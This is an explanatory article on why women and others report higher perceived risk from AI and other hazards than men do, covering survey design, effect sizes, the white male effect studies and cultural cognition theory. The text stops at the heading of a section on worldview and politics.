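# Gender and parenthood differences in perceived AI risk, and their consequences for policy

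## What do surveys measure when they ask whether AI is risky?

Perceived risk is a person's own judgement, reported in a survey, of how dangerous something is, which may differ from the actual danger. In surveys about artificial intelligence (AI), women on average report higher perceived risk than men. The gender gap is the women's figure minus the men's on the same question. Parents, meaning adults with a child under 18, are reputed to worry more than other adults, and many people expect them to worry more about AI too. Both comparisons matter for policy because elected officials watch public opinion and men hold most of the jobs building AI.

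Psychologists were studying who fears which hazards long before chatbots existed. One of their best-known findings, the white male effect, is that white men in the United States rate many hazards as less risky, on average, than white women and people of other races do.

### The psychology of perceived risk

In the 1970s psychologists began to ask why the public feared some hazards, especially nuclear power, far more than engineers' estimates of deaths seemed to warrant. In what is called the psychometric approach, Paul Slovic and his colleagues had people rate many hazards on numerical scales and looked for the qualities that went with high ratings. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) is the classic summary of this approach. The two clusters of qualities that mattered most were dread, which people feel towards hazards that seem catastrophic, fatal and beyond their control, and unfamiliarity,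 which covers hazards that are new, invisible or poorly understood. Later work added trust, since people who trust the institutions in charge of a hazard tend to rate it as safer. AI is new, hard to see at work and outside most people's control, so high risk ratings for it are unsurprising.

Slovic concluded from this work in 1999 that "danger is real, but the concept of risk is socially constructed," a line quoted in Science News' *Risky Business*. His example was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. An analyst can count deaths per million people exposed or years of life lost, which gives more weight to the death of a child, and neither measure is the correct one. The problem is harder for AI because many of the harms people have in mind lie in the future and cannot be checked against records of past deaths. A gender gap alone therefore does not show that women overestimate the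 danger or that men underestimate it.

### Five kinds of question

Many surveys ask people to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. Beatrice Magistro, who studies AI governance at Northeastern University, and her co-authors surveyed about 3,000 Americans and Canadians. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that generative AI's risks outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar scale, from 1 (AI is always an opportunity for human society) to 7 (always a risk).

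A balance question combines two judgements in one number, so someone who expects great benefits and great harms can give the same middle answer as someone who expects little of either. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports separate ratings for risks and benefits. In that survey, 57% of US adults rated the risks to society as high, 25% rated the benefits as high, and 15% did both. A woman may score higher than a man on a balance question because she expects more harm or because she expects less benefit. The second reason may play some part, since women in Magistro's survey were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they did not know what AI's benefits were, according to Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026).

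Other questions are about feelings. Pew regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. A person can be concerned because AI is making colleagues lazy, without thinking it poses a more serious danger.

A third approach is to ask what effect people expect. *Americans and AI 2026*, another Pew survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), asked about AI's impact over the next 20 years on society and on "you, personally". Forty per cent expected a negative impact on society and 31% on themselves. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this distinction may matter less than those figures imply. It had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts judge short descriptions of what AI might do, such as creating many jobs or treating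 humans as a threat. Ratings of personal and social risk tracked each other so closely that the team dropped the social scale from its analysis. The two results are compatible, because people may rank the same developments as worst for themselves and for society while expecting society to fare worse overall.

Researchers can also ask about specific harms. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) contains eight such items, each with seven answers from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". It also includes a balance question and a set of questions on whether AI will be good or bad for jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life.

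The most extreme version of the question asks for the chance of a catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard talk on whether AI could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. The median answer was 50% before the talk and 70% afterwards. The audience had chosen to attend, so the results can't be generalised to the public, but they show that answers to this kind of question can shift considerably in one evening.

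When a question doesn't specify a harm, respondents choose which one to consider. Pew asked the 57% who rated AI's risks as high for their main reason. The most common answer, given by 27% of them, was that AI erodes human abilities and relationships. Inaccurate information was mentioned by 18%, loss of control over AI by 17%, and misuse, including crime, by 11%. A high rating on a general risk question is therefore poor evidence that someone fears a catastrophe.

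Survey questions about AI risk measure different attitudes, so a gender gap on one question may not appear on another, even in the same survey. In Pew Research Center's June 2025 survey, 55% of women and 45% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. Yet 57% of both said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and slightly more men than women (62% against 60%) wanted more control. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, measured nine attitudes among 1,151 adults recruited through mailing lists, social media and public institutions. After correction for multiple comparisons, women and men differed on three: suspicion of surveillance and misuse, discomfort in dealing with AI directly, and openness to learning about it. No reliable difference remained in fear of losing jobs to AI or fear of machines turning against people.

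Small design choices change the gap too. Gottfried and colleagues offered "not sure" as an answer, and 22% of women and 16% of men chose it on the personal question. Thirty-three per cent of women and 27% of men expected a negative effect, a gap of 6 points. Excluding the unsure respondents widens that gap to about 10 points. The share expecting a *positive* effect was 12 points higher among men. Whether a statement is favourable or unfavourable can matter as well, because some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. The questionnaire in *Attitudes towards AI* therefore mixes the two kinds.

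### Who answers

One of the two main ways pollsters reach people is through a probability panel, which they recruit by drawing names or addresses at random from the population. Pew mails letters to randomly chosen households and invites the adult with the next birthday. The selection is random, but people can decline the invitation. Gottfried and colleagues report that 87% of the panel members they contacted for the February 2026 survey took part, but the response rate was 3% once they counted everyone who had ignored the first letter, declined to join or since dropped out. Pew then weights the answers, giving more influence to people from underrepresented groups, so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, gender, education and frequency of internet use.

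Companies recruit volunteers for opt-in panels through channels such as banner ads and social media, and often pay them. These panels are cheap, and much academic research on AI attitudes, including Magistro's, relies on them. Pollsters weight these samples too, but weighting can correct only for measured traits. People who sign up for online surveys may well be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, which could bias a survey about AI.

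Some volunteers also answer carelessly or falsely. In December 2023 an opt-in poll for The Economist appeared to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, a result that Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls almost certainly wrong. A month later, Pew Research Center asked its probability panel the same question in the same words. According to WPXI, a Pittsburgh television station, 3% of respondents under 30 agreed.

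National averages from opt-in panels are often close to the truth, but estimates for smaller groups are less reliable. NORC (2025), a research organisation at the University of Chicago, cites a Pew test of nine opt-in panels in which errors reached 15 points for some groups and were largest for Hispanic, Black and young adults. Comparing all women with all men is therefore more reliable than comparing, for example, Black mothers with white fathers. Careless answers probably shrink most measured gender gaps, because people who click at random or misstate their gender make the two groups look more alike.

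### How large a gap is

Even a perfect random sample differs a little from the population by chance. The margin of error expresses this variation as a range, usually set so that it would contain the true figure in 95 samples out of 100. The range is wider for smaller groups. In Pew's February 2026 survey, the margin was 1.6 percentage points for all 5,119 adults, 2.3 for the men, 2.1 for the women and 5.6 for the 554 Asian adults.

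The margin of error for a gap between two groups is larger than the margin for either group alone, because chance can push the two figures in opposite directions. It equals the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For men and women in this survey, that is about 3.1 points, so a gender gap of 2 points would be indistinguishable from no gap. If the Asian respondents were split equally by gender, the margin for their gender gap would be roughly 11 points. Claims about how gender and race combine therefore need very large samples, which many surveys lack. Strictly speaking, an opt-in panel has no margin of error in this sense, because the calculation assumes random selection.

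A real gap between groups can still be small. To compare gaps measured on different scales, researchers divide each gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. The result is an effect size called Cohen's *d*. By the usual convention, which Uğur and Dursun follow, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The three gender differences they found were each about 0.2.

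An invented example shows what such a number means. Suppose that women average 5.0 and men 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, that the standard deviation is 2.5 in both groups, and that the answers follow a bell curve. The gap is 0.5 points and the effect size is 0.5 divided by 2.5, or 0.2. Now draw one woman and one man at random. The chance that she gives the higher rating is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.14) \approx 0.56$$

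where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. She scores higher about 56% of the time, and he does in the other 44%. Anyone trying to guess a stranger's gender from the answer alone would be right about 54% of the time, hardly better than with a coin. Group averages of this kind say very little about individuals.

The difference between the groups matters more at the extremes. With the same invented figures, 2.3% of men and 3.6% of women lie more than two standard deviations above the men's average, so women would make up about three-fifths of the most worried people. If a pollster called everyone above the midpoint between the two averages "worried", 54% of women and 46% of men would count as worried. An 8-point gap in a poll can therefore describe the same difference as an effect size of 0.2.

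Magistro's real figures are close to the invented ones: women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, a gap of 0.49 points. Northeastern Global News wrote that women were "about 11% more likely" to think the risks outweigh the benefits, but the 11% appears to come from the ratio of the two averages, not from a count of people. Both averages are below 5, so the typical woman and the typical man each leaned slightly against the statement.

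### What lies behind a gap

Two groups can differ for reasons that have little to do with the trait that defines them. Parents of young children are mostly in their thirties and forties, and views of AI vary with age. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, against 39% of those aged 30 to 49. Parents will therefore seem less worried than childless people in their twenties, even if having children changes nothing. Age is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both who belongs to the group and how people answer. The usual remedy is to compare people of the same age or adjust for age statistically. Pew found that Asian Americans were more optimistic about AI than other groups, even after adjusting for gender, age, income and education.

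Gender is different because a person's education, job and income do not determine whether that person is a woman, so they are seldom confounders of a gender gap. They are more likely to be part of how the gap arises, which researchers call mediation. Magistro's team offered respondents a choice between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing, and more women than men took the certain sum. If people who avoid gambles also rate AI as riskier, this general caution could explain some of the gender gap. In the invented example, suppose the gap of 0.5 points fell to 0.3 among women and men who had made the same choice. Caution would then account for 0.2 points of the gap, provided that it shapes views of AI and that nothing else causes both. A poll with a large raw gap and a study with a small "adjusted" one may therefore be consistent, because adjusting for a mediator removes the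 part of the gap that it explains.

A moderator changes the size of a gap. In an experiment, the same team described an employer that was considering generative AI and varied the probability that the change would create more jobs than it destroyed. At a probability of 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 out of 5 and men's 2.98. When job gains were certain, the difference disappeared. The probability moderated the gap but cannot have mediated it, because women and men were given the same probabilities. One variable can both mediate and moderate a gap. Women were more cautious than men in the choice between sums of money, and The Brighter Side of News reports that a clear gender gap in views of AI appeared only among the cautious. Women and men who were willing to gamble saw about the same risk in AI.

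## Why did white men rate hazards lower than everyone else?

Early research on perceived risk compared hazards more often than it compared people. By the early 1990s several dozen studies had found that women rated hazards as more dangerous than men did, but few researchers had looked at race. Slovic's team came across the white male effect while analysing a survey on environmental health. "We just happened to run the data by race and gender," he told Science News.

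Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, reported that white men rated hazards lower than everyone else did. Between November 1992 and January 1993, interviewers surveyed a random sample of 1,512 Americans by telephone, with a response rate of 51%. Respondents rated the health risk that each of 25 hazards posed to the American public, from 1 (almost no risk) to 4 (high risk). The hazards included nuclear waste, pesticides, smoking, suntanning, stress, floods and commercial flights. Each person's hazard index was the average of their 25 ratings.

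White men averaged 2.8 on this index, white women 3.1, nonwhite men 3.1 and nonwhite women 3.3. The nonwhite group included 113 Black, 58 Hispanic, 28 American Indian and 15 Asian respondents. White women rated all 25 hazards significantly higher than white men did, and nonwhite men rated 20 of them significantly higher, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such large differences. Nonwhite men and nonwhite women differed significantly only in their ratings of stress. More than half of white men still rated smoking, street drugs and AIDS as high risks.

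The finding that nonwhite men and women barely differed is weaker than it looks, because the sample contained only 97 nonwhite men and 117 nonwhite women. A gender gap among them had to be roughly two and a half times as wide as one among white respondents to be statistically significant. Based on rounded averages, the gap was 0.3 points for white respondents and 0.2 for nonwhite respondents. Slovic's group interviewed 520 nonwhite people in a later survey. *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk* (Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic, 2004) analysed that survey and found that nonwhite women rated 10 of 19 hazards significantly higher than nonwhite men did, although only two of those differences remained significant under a stricter test.

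### The case against biology

Most explanations of the gender gap had focused on what was different about women. Some researchers pointed out that women give birth and learn from childhood to care for others. Others thought that women's vulnerability to violence made them alert to other dangers, or that women knew less about technology because schools and universities discouraged them from studying science.

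The knowledge explanation fits the evidence poorly. Women also gave higher ratings to alcohol and AIDS, which are not technologies. Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic tested the explanation more directly by surveying a random sample of scientists in Colorado and New Mexico who belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997), they reported that women saw substantially more risk in nuclear technologies than men did. Neither scientific training nor attitudes to nature and technology accounted for the difference. Field also mattered, with life scientists seeing more risk than physical scientists.

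Flynn and colleagues argued against a biological explanation. If biology made women more cautious than men, it should do so among people of every race, yet they found almost no gender gap among nonwhite respondents. They suggested that white men see less risk because they run, and gain the most from, many of the activities that create hazards. Women and nonwhite men, they argued, have less power over hazards, gain less from many technologies and are more vulnerable to harm. The team acknowledged that its survey could not fully test this explanation.

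Margo Wilson, a psychologist at McMaster University, told Science News that the researchers had misunderstood what a biological explanation would be. She and her colleague Martin Daly had argued that young single men may attract mates by ignoring certain dangers. She thought questions about nuclear power could not test that theory, because nuclear power is too recent for evolution to have shaped people's reactions to it. She also argued that culture can hide a biological difference. In every culture she and Daly had studied, men killed men at a higher rate than women killed women, yet women in Chicago killed other women more often than men in England killed other men.

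Discrimination or heavy pollution could raise nonwhite men's risk ratings to the level of nonwhite women's and hide a gender difference that exists in every group. There is no obvious biological reason for white and nonwhite men to differ, so biology cannot explain the whole white male effect, though it could still explain part of the gender gap.

### The 246 men

White men made up 41% of the 1992–93 sample but more than two-thirds of the people in the lowest quarter of the hazard index. Other white men gave high ratings, and Flynn and colleagues wanted to know how the low raters differed from them.

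The researchers ranked the 616 white men by hazard index. Starting with the lowest scorer, they moved men one at a time into a separate group until the average of the remaining white men matched the average of all women and nonwhite men. They moved 246 men and left 370. They then compared the 246 with the other 1,243 respondents.

| | The 246 white men | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Have a college or postgraduate degree | 42.7% | 26.3% |
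| Have a household income above $50,000 | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| Are politically conservative | 48.0% | 33.2% |
| Trust government and industry to manage the risks of technology | 48.0% | 31.1% |
| Trust the experts who build, operate and regulate nuclear plants | 62.6% | 39.7% |
| Accept that society may impose very small risks without consent | 31.7% | 20.8% |
| Think the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights | 42.7% | 30.9% |
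| Oppose letting local residents close a badly run nuclear plant | 50.4% | 25.1% |

These figures led to an exaggerated picture of the low-rating white man as rich, educated, conservative and trusting of authority. Only a third of the 246 had a high income, and fewer than half had a degree. Fewer than half called themselves conservative, and fewer than half trusted government and industry.

The differences in education, income and politics also do not explain why white men as a whole gave lower ratings. Flynn and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates how strongly two traits are associated while holding others constant. On a standardised scale where 0 means no association, the link between being a white man and the hazard index was 0.33. It fell only to 0.31 when they controlled for education, income, politics, age, perceived control over health risks, the importance people attached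 to technology and the presence of children at home. They did not control for trust in institutions, so trust could still have played a part.

The way the team selected the 246 is a bigger problem. Whenever one group has a lower average than another, removing enough of its lowest scorers will raise the average of the rest to match the other group's. The procedure therefore produces a "low-risk group" even if no distinct group exists and white men as a whole are somewhat less worried.

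A calculation shows how many men to expect in that case. Suppose white men's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread as everyone else's, but centred *d* standard deviations lower. Removing the lowest scorers brings the remaining men level when

$$\frac{\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)} = d$$

where *z* is the cut-off, measured in standard deviations from the white men's average, φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point and Φ(*z*) is the share of white men below it. The association of 0.33 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.71. The cut-off is then −0.14, and 44% of white men fall below it. Flynn and colleagues had to remove 40%. Their result is about what a uniform shift would produce, so it is weak evidence that a special minority of white men caused the effect. There may have been some extra bunching at the bottom, because a uniform shift would make white men about 63% of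 the lowest quarter, slightly less than the share the team observed.

In the comparison group, 101 white women, 16 nonwhite men and 7 nonwhite women also scored below the highest scorer among the 246 white men. These 124 people were a third of all the low scorers. Overall, 40% of white men scored in this range, as did 15% of white women, 16% of nonwhite men and 6% of nonwhite women.

The 124 other people who saw little risk made up only a tenth of the comparison group, so they cannot have changed its averages much. But the comparison does not separate the effects of being a white man from the effects of seeing little risk. If people of any race or gender who trust nuclear engineers tend to give lower ratings, the 246 low-rating white men will look unusually trusting for that reason alone. Comparing them with the 124 would have shown whether they differ from other people who see little risk.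 Comparing them with the 370 remaining white men would have kept race and gender constant. Flynn and colleagues reported neither comparison.

Later accounts often put the group at 30% of white men, although 246 is 40% of 616. The lower figure appears in a 1999 article by Finucane and Slovic, which the statistician Andrew Gelman quoted on his blog (Gelman (2005), in *the white male*), and in the abstract of *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000). *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, a draft by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and others, gives "around one-third". The preprint of the 1994 study does not mention a group of either size. The origin of the 30% is unclear. The published article may have used a stricter cut-off, or a loose approximation may have passed from one paper to the next. When Satterfield and colleagues repeated the procedure on newer data, they had to remove 48% of white men.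 The percentage depends on how far apart the averages are, so it is not an estimate of how many white men belong to a distinct type.

### Trust, vulnerability and injustice

*Gender, race, and perceived risk*, a study Melissa Finucane led at Slovic's firm, Decision Research, was the first large attempt to repeat the finding. Interviewers telephoned 1,204 adults between September 1997 and February 1998, recruiting extra Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents. Each person rated 13 risks to themselves and their families and 27 hazards to the public. According to Science News, women and nonwhite people rated every personal risk and nearly all the public ones higher. White men were also more likely to disagree that they had little control over risks to their health.

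*Sociopolitical Determinants of Perceived Risk, 1998* (Slovic, 2013), the archive record of the survey data, shows that white men trusted the people who manage technology more than other respondents did, but trusted government less. The 1992–93 survey combined government and industry in a single question, so it could not reveal this split. If trust explains part of the effect, it is probably trust in engineers and companies rather than in authority generally.

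Satterfield and colleagues used the same interviews to test whether people see more danger when they feel vulnerable or think society distributes hazards unfairly. Their vulnerability scale, from 1 to 4, combined six questions about discrimination, health, medical care, control over health risks, economic prospects and feeling that one's world is falling apart. White men averaged 1.96, white women 2.05, nonwhite men 2.24 and nonwhite women 2.30. About half of nonwhite respondents said they often felt discriminated against, compared with 18% of white men and 21% of white women. A second scale measured agreement with four statements about minority communities and pollution, including one that these communities lack the political influence to keep hazardous facilities away.

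People who scored high on both the vulnerability and perceived injustice scales gave higher ratings to all 19 hazards in the analysis. In a regression with gender and race alone, the association with perceived risk was 0.28 for gender and 0.22 for race. Adding the two scales reduced the association for race to 0.10, but for gender only to 0.24. Vulnerability and perceived injustice may therefore explain much of the racial difference, but they explain little of the gender gap, as expected given that white women's scores were close to white men's.

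White men who rated hazards low averaged 1.84 on the vulnerability scale, compared with 2.08 for other white men and 2.13 for everyone else. This comparison among white men, which the 1994 study lacked, suggests that feeling secure is associated with seeing less risk even among people of the same race and gender. White men who scored high on both vulnerability and perceived injustice rated hazards much as other high scorers did, but there were only 34 of them, and Satterfield and colleagues called the result suggestive.

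Even the explanation for the racial difference may be partly circular. Agreeing that "I have very little control over risks to my health" is almost a judgement of risk itself, so it is bound to correlate with higher risk ratings. People who wanted the government to keep hazardous facilities out of minority communities also rated mobile phones as noticeably riskier, though phones have no obvious connection with the location of factories. A general tendency to see the world as threatening could produce both answers.

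To explain the gender gap, Satterfield and colleagues considered the older idea that women worry more about health and safety because society expects them to look after others. This could explain why white women differ from white men, but not why nonwhite men also gave high ratings. They also noted that women and men may think of different dangers when they answer the same question. When asked about "violent crime", for example, men tend to think of physical assault and women of rape.

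### Places and groups where the pattern changes

People might also give higher ratings because they live with more danger. In the 1992–93 survey, 45% of white respondents agreed there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with about 65% of nonwhite respondents. If this difference in exposure explains the white male effect, the effect should shrink among people who live near the same hazards.

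Studies of people living near hazards have had mixed results. Satterfield and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Michael Greenberg and Dona Schneider, which found that men and women in neighbourhoods with several serious hazards were equally likely to feel threatened. Marshall (2004), in *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk*, surveyed residents of "Cancer Alley", a heavily polluted stretch of the Mississippi in Louisiana. White men there still gave unusually low risk ratings, and Black women unusually high ones, after adjustment for other variables. Marshall, Picou and Formichella (2003), in *Environmental Risk Perceptions And The White Male Effect*, also found the white male effect near Mobile Bay on the Gulf Coast, where mercury pollution had led to warnings about eating fish.

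People in the same region can have different exposure to pollution, so *Racial Differences in Perceptions of Air Pollution Health Risk*, a study of Greater Houston, adjusted for the cancer risk from industrial and traffic pollution. Before adjustment, Black and Hispanic residents both saw more danger in air pollution than white residents did. After adjustment for exposure and social characteristics, the difference between Hispanic and white residents was no longer significant, but the difference between Black and white residents remained. Exposure seems to help explain the difference for some groups but not to explain it fully for others.

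Asian Americans fit the pattern least well. In the 1997–98 survey, Asian men gave lower ratings than white men for six hazards, and Asian women gave higher ratings than Asian men for only 5 of the 19 that Satterfield and colleagues analysed. The survey had only 101 Asian respondents, so these figures are uncertain. But Palmer (2003), as summarised by Kahan and his co-authors, also found that Taiwanese-American men, like white men, saw less risk than African Americans and Mexican Americans did. If belonging to a minority were enough to raise perceived risk, Asian men should have given higher ratings than white men. Combining all nonwhite people into one group hides such differences. Rivers, Arvai and Slovic (2010) argue in *Beyond a Simple Case of Black and White* that the focus on white men has also obscured how much African Americans differ from one another.

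Sweden is a test of the power explanation, because women there are closer to equality with men than in the United States. Olofsson and Rashid (2011), in *Social Stratification, Living Conditions and the White Male Effect in Sweden*, looked for the white male effect there and considered job insecurity, past crises and social exclusion as possible causes. In a national survey of 1,472 people in the winter of 2005, women and men did not differ significantly in perceived risk, while people with foreign backgrounds perceived more risk than native Swedes. The power explanation predicts this pattern in a country that has reduced inequality more between women and men than between ethnic groups.

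However, an overall average can hide gender differences that point in opposite directions for different risks. Olofsson and Öhman (2015), in *Vulnerability, values and heterogeneity*, analysed Swedish surveys from 2005 and 2008 by type of risk. Men rated familiar and dreaded risks lower than women did, but rated what Olofsson and Öhman call controlled risks higher. Flynn and colleagues had also cited two earlier Swedish surveys, on nuclear waste and prescription drugs, in which men saw less danger than women. Gender seems to matter less in Sweden than in the United States, but it still matters for some hazards, and comparing two countries cannot show that equality is the reason for the difference.

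The choice of hazards may have shaped the American findings too. The 1992–93 list consisted mostly of pollutants, technologies and unhealthy habits, and left out crime and terrorism. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2012), men look more tolerant of risk only when researchers leave out the things that frighten white men, or at least those who favour social hierarchy and self-reliance.

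## Does cultural worldview explain the white male effect?

The cultural explanation goes back to the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people choose which dangers to worry about partly according to which ones threaten the kind of society they favour. Calling an activity dangerous also blames the people who do it, so an argument about pollution is partly about whether industrialists deserve their position.

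Dan Kahan, Donald Braman, John Gastil, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz used this idea to explain the white male effect, proposing that white men who see little risk are defending activities that give them social standing. If so, the effect is not inherently tied to being white or male, and it need not appear for every hazard.

### Two dimensions and two scales

Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions, grid and group. Grid is the extent to which sex, race, age, family or rank determines what a person may do. People with a hierarchical worldview think these traits should determine people's roles, while egalitarians think they should not exclude anyone from a role. Group is the extent to which people depend on one another. Individualists expect people to fend for themselves, while communitarians expect them to share responsibility for everyone's needs.

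The dimensions cross, so a person can be both hierarchical and individualist. Kahan's example, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, is the cowboy in the Marlboro advertisements, who resents outside interference with his ranch but expects his wife, children and ranch hands to keep to their places.

Douglas and Wildavsky expected both individualists and hierarchists to dismiss environmental risks. Individualists would fear that acknowledging the risks would lead to restrictions on markets, and hierarchists would take warnings about them as accusations that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians and communitarians, who already blame industry for inequality and selfishness, would readily believe that industry causes environmental harm.

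Karl Dake, a doctoral student of Wildavsky's, built the first survey measures around 1990, with separate scales for hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism. Some people scored high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, and the theory makes no clear prediction about them. Kahan's team therefore used two scales, each running from one worldview to its opposite. In their 2004 survey, respondents agreed or disagreed with 16 statements for each scale. For example, agreeing that "the women's rights movement has gone too far" raised a person's hierarchy score, and agreeing that too many people expect society to do things for them that they should do for themselves raised the individualism score.

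### Identity-protective cognition

Kahan, Braman and colleagues first called their explanation "cultural status anxiety". In the published article, *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), they renamed it identity-protective cognition and drew more on the psychology of group membership.

Suppose a man with a hierarchical worldview has a senior job in industry, which earns him respect among people who share his values. Someone then claims that his industry is poisoning the environment. If the claim is true, people like him have harmed the public and deserve less respect. He could also lose friends by accepting it. Without meaning to, he looks harder for flaws in the evidence, gives more weight to experts who share his values, and sincerely concludes that the risk is low.

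The same motive can raise perceived risk, because people readily believe that a rival group's activities are dangerous.

By this reasoning, the gender gap in perceived environmental risk should come from hierarchists. In a hierarchical worldview, men gain status in industry and government and women gain it mainly at home, so hierarchical men have more to lose than hierarchical women when industry is criticized. Individualists admire market success in both sexes, and egalitarians have no stake in defending industry. For guns, which are associated with male roles such as hunter and protector, the team expected hierarchical and individualist white men to rate the risks lowest.

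### The 2004 survey

Interviewers telephoned 1,844 American adults between June and September 2004, including an extra sample of Black respondents. The response rate was about 42%. The figures below come from the 2005 draft, *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, which the team revised substantially before publication.

Among white men, 49% were above the median on both hierarchy and individualism, compared with 31% of white women, 11% of Black women and 8% of Black men. Most Black men (58%) and half of Black women were egalitarian and communitarian.

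The environmental questions covered nuclear power, global warming and pollution, and eight questions covered guns. The only abortion question was whether women who have an abortion are endangering their health. The table shows the gender gap among white respondents, in scale points. Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 0.6 for the environment and guns and 0.9 for abortion.

| Worldview of white respondents | Environment | Guns | Abortion |
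|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.09 |

Only gaps above 0.12 are statistically significant. For all three hazards, the gap was widest among hierarchical individualists and not significant among egalitarian communitarians, largely as the team predicted. The team also predicted no gender gap in environmental risk among egalitarian individualists, but white women in that group rated the risk significantly higher than white men did.

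The team tested the pattern with an interaction term, which lets the gender gap vary with worldview:

$$\text{perceived risk} = a + b_1 F + b_2 H + b_3 (F \times H) + \dots$$

Here *F* is 1 for women and 0 for men, and *H* is the hierarchy score. The gender gap at any level of hierarchy is *b*₁ + *b*₃*H*, so a positive *b*₃ means the gap is wider among more hierarchical people. The standardised estimate of *b*₃ was positive and significant for all three hazards: 0.24 for the environment, 0.27 for guns and 0.25 for abortion. The interaction between gender and individualism was significant only for guns.

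Worldview therefore moderates the gender gap. It might also mediate the gap, because men hold more hierarchical views than women. The next table shows the associations with perceived risk before and after adding the two worldview scales. Both sets of figures are adjusted for age, income, education, party and political ideology, among other variables.

| | Environment | Guns | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
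| Being a woman, before | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Being a woman, after | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Being Black, before | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Being Black, after | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| Variation explained, before | 21% | 27% | 18% |
| Variation explained, after | 27% | 40% | 21% |

Adding worldview reduced the gender association by only about a fifth for the environment and guns. It made the racial association for the environment insignificant, but that association had been small before. For guns, controlling for party and ideology had already removed the racial difference.

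The draft nevertheless attributes the whole gender gap in environmental risk to hierarchical white men. Its evidence is another regression, which replaced the worldview scales with a marker for that group. The association with being a woman then fell to a nonsignificant 0.03. But 68% of white men counted as hierarchical, so the marker took most white men out of the comparison. The regression then compared women of every worldview with a mostly egalitarian group of men, which would shrink the gap even if gender made the same difference at every level of hierarchy.

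Kahan reports the same conclusion from a regression, published in the 2007 article, that did include worldview scores and interaction terms. But "entirely" is too strong, because there is also a gap among egalitarian individualists. The survey supports the narrower claim that the gender gap is much wider among people with hierarchical views.

### Why the abortion question matters

Hierarchists worried least about the environment and guns but most about abortion. Feeling secure or trusting authority should have made them calm about abortion too, so neither alone explains why white men gave low risk ratings.

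The team had predicted this. Some hierarchical women gain respect as mothers and homemakers, and they may see legal abortion as a sign that society now values careers more. This gives them a reason to believe abortion is dangerous, just as hierarchical men have a reason to believe industry is safe. Among white respondents, hierarchical women gave abortion the highest risk ratings. Egalitarian women did not differ significantly from egalitarian men, which is hard to explain if women are more cautious about every hazard or feel more exposed to medical harm.

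The evidence is still thin because it rests on one question, which asks whether abortion damages women's health. Someone who thinks abortion is wrong may agree just to express disapproval.

Race did not follow the prediction either. Black respondents rated abortion as more dangerous than other respondents did, and the difference remained after controlling for worldview. When the team later looked for a reason, it found that Black egalitarians held more traditional views of gender roles than other egalitarians. The team suggested that some Black Americans affirm conventional family values to rebut racist stereotypes, but called this conjecture.

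### How much worldview explains

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thought cultural theory was wrong. His main evidence, in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998), was how little it explained. He gave Dake's scales to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. On average, the scales accounted for 9.3% of the variation in concern about 36 social problems and 3.4% of the variation in ratings of 51 risks. European studies had found about 5%. A person's average rating of the other risks was a far better predictor of how they rated a given risk, so much of the variation came from a general tendency to give high or low ratings.

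Kahan blames Dake's scales, which often measured worldviews unreliably. Sjöberg had anticipated this defence and calculated that correcting for unreliability would raise the European figure only from 5% to 7%. In the 2004 survey the new scales added 6 percentage points for the environment, 13 for guns and 3 for abortion. The result for guns is much higher than anything Sjöberg found, but Kahan's team had picked hazards that were already contentious in America, while Sjöberg averaged across dozens of hazards, many of which were not.

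A low percentage is less damaging to an explanation of group differences than it sounds, because gender itself explains little of the variation between individuals. For two groups of equal size, the share of variation explained by a gap of *d* standard deviations is

$$\frac{d^2}{d^2+4}$$

The environmental gap between white women and white men in 2004 was about half a standard deviation, or 6% of the variation. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations is only 1% of the variation. A worldview scale that explains 5% could in principle account for a gap of that size. Sjöberg's figures are a good reason to doubt that culture is the main source of people's fears, but they do not show why men and women differ.

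### Worldview and politics

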